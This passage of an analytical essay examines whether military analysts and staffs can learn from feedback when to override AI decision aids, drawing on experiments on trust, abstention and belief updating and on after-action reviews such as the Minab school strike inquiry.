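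In Case B, a staff might ask the aid ten times where the enemy will attack and get "north" nine times. That does not make the chance of a northern attack 90%, because all ten runs may have started from the same mistaken report. The staff would then be as badly off as the person Kahneman and Klein describe, who has several flimsy reports that repeat one another.

### Abstention

An aid could withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong. How well this marks likely errors depends on how well the designers choose the cases, but withholding advice also affects how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make financial decisions with an AI adviser. The adviser twice displayed "No advice available" to about half of them. Among the 115 participants who rated their own expertise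 highest, those who had seen this message accepted 53.3% of later advice, compared with 38.2% for those who had not. Among the other participants, acceptance was 68.1% with the message and 73.4% without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

The researchers attribute the rise among self-rated experts to relief from having to weigh every recommendation. They withheld advice at random and gave only sound advice, so the experiment cannot show whether people would learn from an aid that withheld advice when it was likely to be wrong. Such an aid would also leave the analyst with the errors it makes confidently, which are the hardest to spot.

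### Age of data and unfamiliar conditions

Old data can mislead an aid because vehicles move, but anyone can check the data's age from a time stamp without relying on the model's account of itself. Khaitan and colleagues met a version of this problem in mathematics. The model listed five conjectures as open that other people had already resolved, and the researchers name stale literature as one source of its misplaced confidence. How quickly data becomes outdated depends on the target. A week-old image probably still shows where a bridge is, but probably not where a mobile missile launcher is.

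The person using the aid also has to see the time stamp. In Case A, each label belongs to one image with one date. In Case B, a language model may combine a week-old satellite image and an hour-old patrol report into a single sentence about where the enemy is. The staff then can't tell how old each piece of information is unless the designers keep sources and dates beside the text.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, cites evidence that a model's self-assessment gets worse when conditions shift, even if it was informative before. A unit that learned to use the aid's confidence figures in one theatre may therefore find them least reliable when it arrives in another. Kahneman and Klein think that experts are good at noticing when a situation fits no familiar pattern. This skill might help people notice when the aid is unreliable, but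 it detects what is new to them rather than what is new to the aid. For example, an analyst who is new to snow would distrust the aid for no reason if it had trained on thousands of snowy images.

Software may be able to detect likely errors better than an analyst can. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) reports that improbable wording in a prompt, as measured by the model's own probabilities, is a reliable sign of error even before the model answers. The tests covered matters such as idiom and metaphor, which are very different from intelligence reports. An analyst cannot see these probabilities, but an interface could use them to display a warning.

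Another approach is to collect an aid's errors and look for what they have in common. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) has a language model do this to teach users which kinds of question the aid is likely to get wrong. The model is told to name specific characteristics and avoid vague descriptions such as "complex". Trainers could hold their own lessons to the same standard, for example by warning analysts about "vehicles under nets" rather than "difficult images", because the first description tells them what to look for.

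### Fluent argument

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) concludes that fluency and citations strongly influence how people judge a language model's answers, and that both can hide factual errors.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants never learned the correct answers, a consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time, and a consistently right one persuaded them 38% of the time. (Participants who got feedback came to trust the accurate model more.) True claims had an advantage only with people who were already very confident in their own answer.

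This false sign is mostly a problem for Case B. The label "tank" comes with no reasons, but an estimate of enemy intent may come with four paragraphs of them, and they may be just as persuasive when the estimate is wrong.

### What people did with the signs they had

A good sign helps only if people use it to choose which advice to reject. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, where the aid was right about 75% of the listings, participants overrode 30.5% of the advice. Correct advice accounted for 20.8 of those percentage points and incorrect advice for 9.7, so more than two-thirds of the overrides rejected correct advice.

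Participants had a slight ability to tell wrong advice from right, overriding about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. But right advice was three times as common, so their overrides introduced more errors than they corrected. They judged between 61.8% and 66.9% of listings correctly, depending on what the aid showed them, whereas someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%.

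How much skill would have been enough follows from the aid's accuracy. Suppose there are two possible answers, the aid is right with probability *p*, and a person overrides a share *w* of its wrong advice and a share *r* of its right advice. Overriding then gains (1 − *p*)*w* correct answers per case and loses *pr*, so it pays only if

*w* / *r* > *p* / (1 − *p*).

Overriding an aid that is right 75% of the time improves accuracy only if a person is more than three times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. The car buyers' ratio was about 1.4. For an aid that is right 95% of the time, the ratio must exceed 19. The more accurate the aid, the better a sign of error must distinguish wrong advice from right advice before anyone should act on it.

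Mishra and colleagues gave participants more information in the hope that it would help, but it changed how often they followed the aid without improving how well they told right advice from wrong. Participants who saw the aid's separate assessments from photographs and specifications followed right advice more often than those who did not (74.7% against 69.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). When the two assessments agreed, showing them cut the overriding of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Written explanations also made people follow right advice more often, but had no clear effect on how they treated wrong advice.

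The experiment shows that people will read meaning into an uninformative cue, but not that they would fail to learn an informative one. By design, agreement between the assessments carried no information about accuracy, and participants never learned which of their decisions were right. They were also ordinary car buyers with no training in the task. The two assessments came from the same model, so their agreement was rather like that of two reports from a single informant. An analyst could easily make the same mistake by reading meaning into agreement between an aid's radar and camera channels.

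### When reliance is deliberate

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, meaning judgments that come to mind automatically, often without the person knowing which cue prompted them. But people can also decide whether to rely on an aid by reasoning deliberately. An analyst can go through a checklist, and a staff can spend an afternoon arguing over a draft plan. One could reasonably object that the conditions do not apply to people who are reasoning step by step.

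The validity condition still applies when analysts have time to work through a checklist. If no available sign distinguishes the aid's right answers from its wrong ones, an hour's thought will do no better than a glance. However, extra time does make more signs available. A staff with an afternoon to spare can trace a claim back to the original report, look up the date of an image or ask for a new drone flight.

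The practice condition is much weaker if people can use signs that others discovered. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Researchers questioned them about specific incidents and identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A later team turned the findings into a course for new nurses, who could then learn in a classroom what their colleagues had picked up over years.

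Something similar could work for Case A. If a research team compared ten thousand of the aid's labels with the ground truth and found that the aid fails on vehicles under nets, the team could tell every analyst in one sentence. Someone still needs accurate feedback to find the pattern, but that person need not be the analyst. For weak patterns this may be the only way, since people have trouble detecting them and apply them less consistently than a formula would.

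Practice still has a role, because checking takes effort and people often skip it. In a well-known puzzle that Kahneman and Klein cite, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, though a few seconds of arithmetic would show that it costs five. About half of the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT get it wrong. People also tend to become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. An analyst with forty images waiting cannot deliberate over each label and has to decide quickly which ones to check. That decision is probably intuitive, and both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to it.

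For plans, where there is more time, they recommend Klein's premortem method. The team imagines that the plan has ended in disaster, and each member spends two minutes writing down the reasons. The method can be used without evidence that anyone has learned from past errors, and it makes it easier for a junior officer to voice doubts about a plan the commander likes. But a team can also think of reasons why a good plan might fail. A staff that held a premortem on a language model's draft would probably find flaws in it, but still wouldn't know whether its own plan would have had fewer.

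## What operations and intelligence work reveal about past decisions

Even if an aid's errors follow a learnable pattern, an analyst has to find out which of its past recommendations were wrong to learn it. Operations often provide poor information about this. The outcome may not be known until months later, or something other than the decision may have caused it. Sometimes the outcome is visible only if the analyst accepted the advice, and sometimes the decision itself changes what happens.

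### Delay

People learn from an outcome by connecting it with what they saw and did at the time. The longer they wait, the more they forget, and meanwhile they keep making the same kind of decision. Suppose an aid nominates 50 targets a day for an officer to review, and he hears about errors 60 days later. He will have made 3,000 decisions before he hears about any errors from the first day, and he may have moved to another post by then.

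A wrong label can also survive for years if nobody acts on it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of major US operations against Iran, a missile struck an elementary school in Minab. The United States had listed the building as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool in 2019. The tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. Analysts looked at the building several more times, but nobody corrected the entry.

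The label came from a database, not an AI aid, but users of either face the same difficulty. There may be no event that exposes a wrong label until someone acts on it.

The lessons of the strike also spread slowly, partly because few people were allowed to see them. The investigators submitted their findings in April, and US Central Command, which runs the operations against Iran, was still reviewing them in late June. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (Cohen, 2026) cites sources who said the command had "locked down" service members' interviews so that only a handful of officers could see them. Commanders who were still ordering strikes might have used that information to avoid similar mistakes.

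### Strike reviews as a record

After a strike, US forces carry out a three-stage battle damage assessment. The first two stages answer basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. In the third, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all relevant imagery and other intelligence to establish what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission.

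In the Minab case, the military finished the first two stages within a week, and they indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, which Cohen's sources said almost always comes immediately after a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the separate investigation replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time, but one of the sources disagreed.

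A finding that the weapon hit its intended target is little evidence that the target was correctly labelled, since a building on the target list may turn out to be a school. At Minab, evidence that the intelligence was out of date emerged within about a week, but this error was unusually conspicuous. The Los Angeles Times gives an estimate of 120 children killed and nearly 200 people in all, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. If the building had been an empty warehouse, people would have had much less reason to ask what it was. Officers may therefore hear mainly about the aid's most harmful errors, which may not resemble its most common ones.

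A strike can also damage a target without disabling it. Safehouse Briefing's *Signals to Watch* (2026), a newsletter, gives the example of a collapsed tunnel entrance, where the enemy may have already moved the equipment or may soon rebuild. It also relays press reports that classified US assessments of the same campaign concluded Iran had kept about 70% of its missile stockpile, after public claims that the strikes had largely "obliterated" its military infrastructure. The figure is third-hand, and later intelligence may change it. Still, a staff judging whether its plan had worked would have reached opposite conclusions from the two accounts.

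These problems extend beyond one war. Loucks (2026) wrote *The Assessment Gap in U.S. Counter-Terrorism Strikes* after eight years of helping to decide whether American counter-terrorism spending was working. The records can also disappear. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon cut key civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. If software drafts the assessments, officers may use one AI aid's output to judge another's.

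An overall error rate for battle damage assessment would be very useful, but calculating one requires knowing the actual results of a representative sample of strikes. That is seldom possible on enemy territory while the fighting lasts.

### Confounding

Even a prompt and accurate account of the outcome may reveal little about the decision because of confounding, where other things also affected the outcome. The official who spoke to Cohen said that the failures behind the Minab strike went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. An analyst's note went unread, and the databases were not connected. The military also has an optional check on the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

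The same article cites earlier reports that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model built in, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Suppose such an aid nominates a building based on an old database entry, an officer accepts, and the building turns out to be a school. The officer could blame the aid, the database, the lack of a check or his own haste. If he decides that the aid is unreliable in general, he will also start to override nominations that are based on recent imagery, and he will still not have learned to check how old the data is.

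Luck is another cause, and the results of battle plans depend heavily on it. In an invented example, good plans succeed 60% of the time and poor ones 40%. If half of all plans are good, seeing a plan succeed raises the chance that it was good from 50% to only 60%. Seeing the results of one good plan and one poor plan is not much more informative. In 48% of such pairs, both plans succeed or both fail, and in another 16% the poor plan succeeds while the good one fails.

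Telling the two apart reliably takes about 77 plans of each kind, or 154 in all. With that many, a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false positive would detect the difference 80% of the time. No commander sees close to 154 major plans carried out. An officer who took part in one major operation a year for thirty years would see 30, and with 15 of each kind the same test would detect the difference less than a third of the time. Someone would also have to sort the plans into good and poor without being influenced by how they turned out. That is difficult because people tend to judge decisions by their results, a tendency called outcome bias, which *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) investigated.

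In that example, the good and poor plans faced equally hard missions. In practice, a staff may follow the aid's draft when the situation is routine and discard it when the situation looks desperate. The staff's own plans will then fail more often, even if it was right to override the aid every time. Observing more operations won't correct this error, because the staff's own plans will still be the ones used on harder missions. The staff would have to compare missions of similar difficulty, and it will have even fewer of those.

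### A naval game with two AI advisers

*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) examines what people do when an outcome depends on a series of decisions and on advice from more than one AI. The US Office of Naval Research supported the work. Participants commanded an aircraft carrier group with five aircraft, which could defend their own carrier or attack the enemy's. Each game lasted up to seven minutes. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend and another recommended how many to send to attack, and the participant had 30 seconds to decide.

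During each game, participants could see a running score and the state of the aircraft. At the end, a box showed the final score, with any negative score displayed as zero. Participants had to work out for themselves which of their earlier decisions had produced the result.

Neither adviser was entirely reliable, and participants did best when they followed some recommendations and overrode others. The defence adviser tended to recommend sending several aircraft together as soon as the enemy arrived, but participants who sent them later and a few at a time tended to score higher. The attack adviser favoured attacking early, though timing made less difference to the score in attack. Participants who lost should therefore have looked first at how they were defending.

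Thirty people took part, and the researchers analysed data from 26, each of whom played six games after two practice rounds. They compared each person's strategy from one game to the next. Whether people changed strategy depended on both the result and the strategy they had been using. After a displayed score of zero, people who had sent most of their aircraft to attack, or who had defended in the way the defence adviser recommended, were much more likely to change than people who had kept most of their aircraft back to defend. After a positive score, people who had mostly attacked were much less likely to change.

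Heavy losses made people more cautious. They moved towards defensive strategies more after games that ended at minus 4 or worse than after games that ended at plus 4 or better (p = 0.043). When the researchers counted any score of minus 1 or worse as a loss and any score of plus 1 or better as a win, the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.135).

The clearest sign of misplaced blame was attack timing. After a bad result, many participants who had attacked early switched to attacking late, even when they left their defence unchanged. They dropped the attack adviser's approach but kept a defence that probably contributed more to the loss. Parakh and Feigh conclude that people struggled to work out which adviser's recommendations to change. They suggest that players associated losing with too little defence, so they held aircraft back without reconsidering how they used them.

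One would expect this in Case B, where a staff might receive an estimate of the enemy from one model and a draft plan from another. If the operation fails, the staff may rewrite the plan next time and leave the estimate unchanged, because the plan is easier to change.

However, the study cannot establish that delay was the cause, because it had no comparison group that received immediate feedback. It was also small. The 26 participants, who were video-game players aged 18 to 39 and not naval officers, provided at most 130 pairs of consecutive games, divided among six strategies, and several results only just reach statistical significance.

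The evidence about blame is also indirect. After every game, participants rated their trust in each adviser and reported any advice they thought was completely wrong, but Parakh and Feigh did not analyse those answers and instead inferred blame from what participants did. They also identified the best strategy from the scores in these games, without proving that it was best. They judged participants against the sequence of advice that the AI gave when it played without a human, but a participant who departed from that sequence then saw different advice, so the comparison is not exact.

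The game's design could also mislead anyone who judges advice by results. The researchers used fully trained advisers in the medium and hard games and poorly trained ones in the easy games, where scores were generally highest. A participant who trusted the advisers more after winning would therefore have tended to trust the worse ones. Real operations could easily produce the same pattern if a unit saved its best software for its most difficult missions.

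### One-sided feedback

Einhorn and Hogarth (1978) asked in *Confidence in Judgment* why people remain so confident in judgments that are often wrong. Part of their answer was that people usually see what happens after they say yes, but seldom learn what would have happened if they had said no. They restated the argument in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981) with the example of an employer, who cannot find out how the rejected applicants would have performed.

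Battle damage assessment has the same limitation because it happens only after a strike. If an officer rejects a nominated target, there is no damage to assess and usually no reason to find out what the target was.

In an invented example, an aid nominates 100 sites as enemy positions. An officer accepts 70 and overrides 30. Later assessments show whether each of the 70 accepted sites was an enemy position.

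| | The aid was right | The aid was wrong | What the officer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted (70)** | 63 | 7 | 63 right, 7 wrong |
| **Overridden (30)** | 18 | 12 | Nothing |
| **All (100)** | 81 | 19 | |

The aid was right 81% of the time, and 18 of the 30 overrides (60%) were mistakes. To the officer, however, the aid appeared to be right 90% of the time, and there was no sign of a bad override. The officer made the correct decision on 75 sites, whereas accepting every nomination would have been correct on 81.

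The officer has some ability to tell good advice from bad. He overrode 63% of the wrong nominations and only 22% of the right ones, a ratio of about 2.8. By the earlier formula, that ratio would have to exceed about 4.3 for his overrides to improve accuracy. He cannot calculate either the ratio or the threshold, because both depend on the 30 sites that nobody checked.

The same 63 successes out of 70 could have come from a far better officer or a far worse one. If all 30 overridden nominations had been wrong, every override would have been correct. If 27 of them had been right, the officer would have done no better than someone who chose 70 sites at random, because the aid would have been right about 90% of the sites he accepted and 90% of those he overrode. In Einhorn and Hogarth's formal model, a person's success rate depends on how common good cases are and how many the person accepts,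 as well as on the quality of the person's judgment. They found a wide range of conditions in which people could learn to be overconfident in poor judgment and stay overconfident.

The example also assumes that the assessments catch all seven wrong nominations that the officer accepted, which is optimistic. If they catch only three, because the other four were empty buildings that nobody asked about, the officer will believe that 67 of the 70 accepted nominations were right, or 96%.

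People tend not to allow for what they have not seen, though in theory they could. In *What you see*, an experiment by the economist Benjamin Enke, participants formed estimates from a set of signals. Some had every signal on their screen, while others had only some of them but enough information to allow for the rest. The two groups' estimates differed substantially. People whose first signal was high tended to finish with estimates that were too high, and those whose first signal was low with estimates that were too low. The pattern persisted when participants received some feedback.

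The remedy is to follow up some of the rejected cases. The officer's headquarters could pick ten of the 30 overridden sites at random and watch each by drone until it was clear what was there. On average, the aid would turn out to have been right about six of them, which would strongly suggest that the officer was overriding it too often. This uses flying hours that the headquarters would probably rather devote to sites it believes are enemy positions. It also works only if someone has kept a list of the sites the officer rejected.

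### Decisions that change their own outcomes

Drone surveillance of a rejected site does not change what the site is, but acting on a warning can change what the enemy does. Suppose an aid predicts that the enemy will cross a river tonight, and the staff moves a battalion to the crossing. The enemy sees the battalion and does not cross. The warning was correct and useful, but it looks like a false alarm the next morning.

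Acting on a correct warning can deter the attack it predicted, which can make a good aid look worse the more a staff uses it. In an invented example, an aid issues 20 warnings, of which 16 are correct, meaning that the enemy will attack unless something stops it. The staff acts on ten warnings, eight of them correct, and its preparations deter half of the attacks. Four attacks take place, so the aid appears to have been right about 40% of these warnings. The staff ignores the other ten, eight of which are also correct, and eight attacks take place. A staff that simply counted attacks would conclude that it had acted on the wrong ten warnings, although both groups were equally reliable.

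In May 1973, amid signs that Egypt might attack, the Israeli army raised its readiness and called up some reservists, although the head of military intelligence thought war unlikely. No attack came, and he appeared to have been right. In early October, Egyptian and Syrian forces massed again, military intelligence again judged war unlikely, and Israel ordered a full mobilisation only on the morning of the attack. It is still unclear whether the measures in May deterred Egypt or whether Egypt had its own reasons to wait, so the Israeli government could not have known whether the May warning had been false.

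The typhoid physician's actions made his forecasts come true, whereas acting on these warnings makes them turn out wrong. Einhorn and Hogarth give a milder example of a self-fulfilling forecast. A waiter in a busy restaurant thinks he can predict who will tip well, and gives those customers better service. They tip well, perhaps only because of the service. To find out, he would have to serve some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well. If his judgment is good, this experiment will cost him money, so he may reasonably choose not to run it.

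For a staff, the same experiment would mean ignoring some warnings to see whether the attacks came. No commander could justify that when lives were at stake. The staff can instead try to learn what the enemy intended from intercepted messages, prisoners or captured documents. These can reveal that an attack was planned and cancelled, but such evidence is patchy and may not turn up until after the war, when the staff has dispersed and the aid is obsolete.

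### Puzzles and mysteries

The four defects so far concern answers that exist but are late, obscure or hidden. Pfaff argues that some questions have no such answer, borrowing a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as identifying an enemy vehicle, has a right answer, and more data and computing power can often bring people closer to it. A mystery has no objectively correct solution, so uncertainty always remains. Pfaff considers predicting the enemy's intentions a mystery, and people may still be able to dispute the assessment after the event.

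On this view, users can base their trust in an aid that labels vehicles on its record, and engineers can retrain it on the labels it got wrong. A record is much less useful for judging an aid that drafts plans or estimates intent. For those aids, Pfaff proposes that commanders ask whether the staff and its software together fit the situation well enough. They would judge over repeated decision cycles whether the system presents relevant information clearly, produces plausible explanations and helps them adapt.

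That standard has the same feedback problems. A staff can check immediately whether a display is accurate and intelligible, but to judge whether the system has helped it adapt, it needs to know how its decisions turned out, and those outcomes are still late and confounded. Plausibility is also a weak test, since Jones and colleagues found that a consistently wrong model could produce persuasive arguments. Einhorn and Hogarth note that it is often hard even to tell whether anyone has learned from experience, and give the example of what, if anything, the United States learned from the Vietnam War.

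Whether a question is a puzzle or a mystery also depends on its wording. "What does the enemy intend?" may never have an agreed answer, partly because the enemy commander may not have decided, but a staff can know by morning the answer to "Will the enemy cross this river before midnight?" If an aid gives probabilities for a few hundred questions like the second, the staff can check whether events it rated at 70% happened about 70% of the time, provided that the staff's own reactions did not change too many of the outcomes.

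A question can also have a definite answer that nobody checks. By Pfaff's account, identifying the building in Minab was a puzzle. It was a school, and anyone who visited could have seen that, but the military's database listed it incorrectly for years.

Pfaff expects machines to eventually handle most or all of the puzzles, leaving soldiers to form hypotheses about enemy intent and weigh courses of action. If he is right, people will increasingly have to accept or override AI advice on the questions where they can learn least from experience about when that advice is wrong.

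### Tasks that return clear answers

People can still learn from operations. Much of a headquarters' work is more routine than predicting an enemy's intentions, and some of it produces quick, unambiguous results. Pfaff groups logistics and maintenance with targeting as areas where validation and good data can justify trust in an aid that describes the current situation.

Fuel is probably the simplest case. Suppose an aid predicts that a battalion will use 40,000 litres tomorrow, and a supply officer thinks it will need 50,000. If she sends 50,000 litres and the battalion uses 41,000, she can see by the next evening that the aid was closer, even though she overrode it. She gets this feedback every day, whether she follows the aid or overrides it. The feedback is imperfect, since a battalion that receives less fuel may drive less, but within a few months she could learn that the aid underestimates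 consumption in mountains or in cold weather.

Some short-range warnings are nearly as good. When a radar system predicts that a rocket will land on a base within a minute, soldiers take cover and soon find out whether it does. Taking cover doesn't affect where the rocket lands, whereas moving a battalion to a river crossing can affect whether the enemy crosses there. If the base shoots at the rocket, it is harder to tell whether the prediction was right, although the attempt to intercept it may confirm that something was there.

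Maintenance falls in between. Suppose an aid predicts that a helicopter's pump will fail within 50 flying hours. The mechanic will find out whether it fails if he overrides the warning and leaves the pump in, but not if he accepts the warning and replaces it. This is the reverse of the targeting example, where the officer gets feedback only when he accepts the aid's recommendation. But a workshop can test the old pump or take it apart, which is much easier than following up a rejected target in enemy territory.

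People may need little more than good records, and a habit of reviewing them, to learn when to override these aids. But the lessons are mostly about pumps and fuel. A staff that has rightly accepted an aid's fuel forecasts for three months has learned almost nothing about how reliable the aid's estimates of the enemy are. Kahneman and Klein's account of fractionated expertise suggests that the staff may still feel more confident in both.

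## What feedback does for reliance on AI in experiments

People seldom find out during operations which of an aid's recommendations were wrong, but an experimenter can tell participants the correct answer after every decision, which is called outcome feedback. This feedback could change how much people rely on the aid overall, or it could help them tell right advice from wrong in each case. An exercise meant to teach people when to override an aid needs to improve their case-by-case judgment, but the experiments offer much better evidence that feedback changes overall reliance.

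### Five conversations with an adviser

The most direct test comes from the persuasion experiments by Jones and colleagues, described earlier, in which a language model argued for assigned answers to five two-option questions. In the first four conversations, the model was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

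In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 students in the second never did. In both, the fifth question was one the student had felt unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not. About half had conversations, and the rest got one-line hints. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong on it.

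| Share who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation | Adviser always right before | Adviser half right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: students saw correct answers | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: students did not see them | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: students saw correct answers | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: students did not see them | 38% | not tested | 48% |

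Feedback changed how much people relied on the adviser. Without it, students followed an adviser that had been wrong all four times about as readily as one that had been right every time.

The 67% is an unwelcome result, though, because all of those students had started with the right answer. After the adviser had been right four times, two-thirds of them switched to a wrong answer it recommended. Among students who had the same adviser but never saw the correct answers, 38% switched. The researchers did not test this difference separately, but the likely explanation is that feedback showed the students that the adviser was good, so they accepted its advice even when it was wrong. Their choice was understandable, because they had just learned that two of their four most recent confident answers were wrong and that the adviser had been right both times.

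Students in the first experiment had learned something about which adviser to follow, but there is some evidence that they could not tell its good advice from its bad. The adviser's fifth answer was right for some students and wrong for others. Students switched to it 82% of the time when it was wrong and 76% of the time when it was right, a difference that could easily be chance. Their accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

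The design gave students no sign of error that they could learn to recognize. The researchers decided when the adviser would be wrong, so students could catch a mistake only if they knew something about the subject. A fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, used a fifth question that participants felt confident about. The model persuaded them 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong (p = 0.06).

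Participants in the fourth experiment also relied heavily on the model before they knew anything about its record. In the first conversation, they took its side in 83% of disagreements, compared with 50% for a human adviser. After the model gave four correct answers, that rate rose only to 90%, an increase that could be due to chance, but it fell to 55% when half of the model's answers were right. If people treat a military aid the same way, feedback will mostly lower their reliance on it, because there is little room for reliance to rise.

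### What people can learn without being told

Some students had noticed errors on their own. Over the first four questions of the third experiment's conversations without feedback, students sided with a disagreeing adviser 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. Yet those who had resisted many of its false claims trusted it no less on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. An analyst who has already spotted an aid's mistake may therefore still benefit when an exercise controller confirms it.

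The experiments also blocked one way of learning without feedback. Earlier studies that Jones and colleagues discuss found that people could sometimes judge a human adviser's quality by whether the adviser agreed with answers they were sure of. In the new experiments, participants were wrong on exactly half of the first four questions and the adviser agreed with them on exactly half, so participants couldn't use agreement to judge the adviser's quality.

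A skilled analyst could learn something about an aid's accuracy from how often the two agree. Suppose there are two possible labels, the analyst is right on 85% of images, and the analyst and the aid err independently. The analyst will agree with an aid that is right 95% of the time on about 82% of images, and with one that is right 70% of the time on only 64%. A staff forecasting enemy intent could learn much less this way. If it is right on only half of a set of yes-or-no questions, it will agree with a good aid and a useless one equally often.

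### Why a mostly right aid is harder to learn about

An adviser that is always wrong is easy to identify, and on a two-option question the person can respond by choosing the other answer. An adviser that was right 90% of the time would be wrong four times in a row only once in 10,000 sets of four. Even so, students in the first experiment who had seen four errors seem to have changed their opinion of the adviser more than their behaviour. They followed the fifth piece of advice 61% of the time, but when asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow this adviser in a real situation, they gave an average answer of 2.5 out of 7.

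Military aids will usually be right, and the analyst has to learn when they fail. In the Case A example, the aid is right on 95% of clear images and 70% of camouflaged ones. An analyst who gets feedback on five typical images, four clear and one camouflaged, will see no errors 57% of the time.

An analyst who already suspects that nets cause trouble would need the correct labels for about 75 images, 15 of them camouflaged, to have an 80% chance of confirming it (with a one-sided test and a 5% risk of a false positive). But that would show only that the aid does worse under nets. Overriding the aid is justified only if the analyst does better than it on those images, and the difference is small, with the analyst right on 80% of them and the aid on 70%. Confirming that difference with the same test would take about 230 camouflaged images, or about 1,150 images in all, assuming two possible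 labels and independent errors.

In the meantime, individual results will often be misleading. When the analyst and the aid disagree about a camouflaged vehicle, the analyst is right about 63% of the time. An analyst who follows a good rule and overrides the aid only in these cases will therefore be told they were wrong after more than a third of the overrides, and may well give up the rule.

### Beliefs that seldom move

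People may also respond weakly to the feedback they do get. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people recruited online worked through three tasks with a simulated AI. The AI was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. On each of ten trials per task, participants chose whether to rely on the AI or answer themselves. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

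The researchers compared these estimates with what Bayes' rule would give. They treated each person's opening belief as if it rested on a number of earlier cases, which they inferred where they could by asking what the person would believe after one right answer or one wrong one. If the opening belief is *p* and it carries the weight of *S* earlier cases, then after *c* right answers and *f* wrong ones the belief should be

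(*Sp* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*).

For example, someone who starts at 70% and gives that estimate the weight of ten cases should drop to about 64% after seeing one error. On average, participants moved only about half as far in the right direction, so this person would say 67%.

They also carried beliefs from one task to another. If a person's estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate in the next was 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracy in one task did not predict its accuracy in the other. This supports the earlier concern that a staff's confidence in an aid's fuel forecasts could spread to the aid's estimates of the enemy.

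*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the average combines two kinds of trial. After 67.3% of trials, participants did not change their stated belief at all. After the rest, they moved it about 95% as far as Bayes' rule implied. They were more likely to change it when the result surprised them. Participants who never changed it in 30 trials were off by an average of about 30 percentage points at the end of a task, compared with 21 for everyone else.

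A person may learn something even if their estimate does not change. Someone who uses only round numbers, for example, may feel slightly less sure after an error and still report 70%. The 95% figure also covers only the occasions when people changed their estimates, so it does not show that they were good learners overall. Biswas and colleagues point out that a belief could also change without affecting reliance, although they did not test for this. The students who rated an adviser as unreliable and then followed it may be an example.

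In this experiment, what people believed about the AI did predict whether they relied on it. But the researchers placed the AI's errors at random within each task, so participants could learn to rely on it for pictures rather than grammar, but not which of its grammar answers to reject. An exercise would have the same limitation if its controllers planted errors at random.

### A re-analysis of 74 studies

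Most research on AI advice gives people no chance to learn from outcomes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies in a 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study had one session and no practice, and the median number of decisions was 30. Only ten studies included conditions with outcome feedback, and none experimentally varied whether participants received it.

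The re-analysis compared the performance of people using the AI with that of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. It expressed the difference as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores and corrects for small samples. This puts results from tasks such as image labelling and house-price estimation on one scale. If analysts' accuracy typically varied by five percentage points around the average, a *g* of 0.12 would mean that analysts with the aid scored 0.6 percentage points higher than the analysts alone or the aid alone, whichever was better.

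Where people can only accept or reject a label, this is partly a measure of discrimination, because beating both scores requires accepting correct labels and rejecting wrong ones.

| Conditions | Number of estimates | Combined *g* | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
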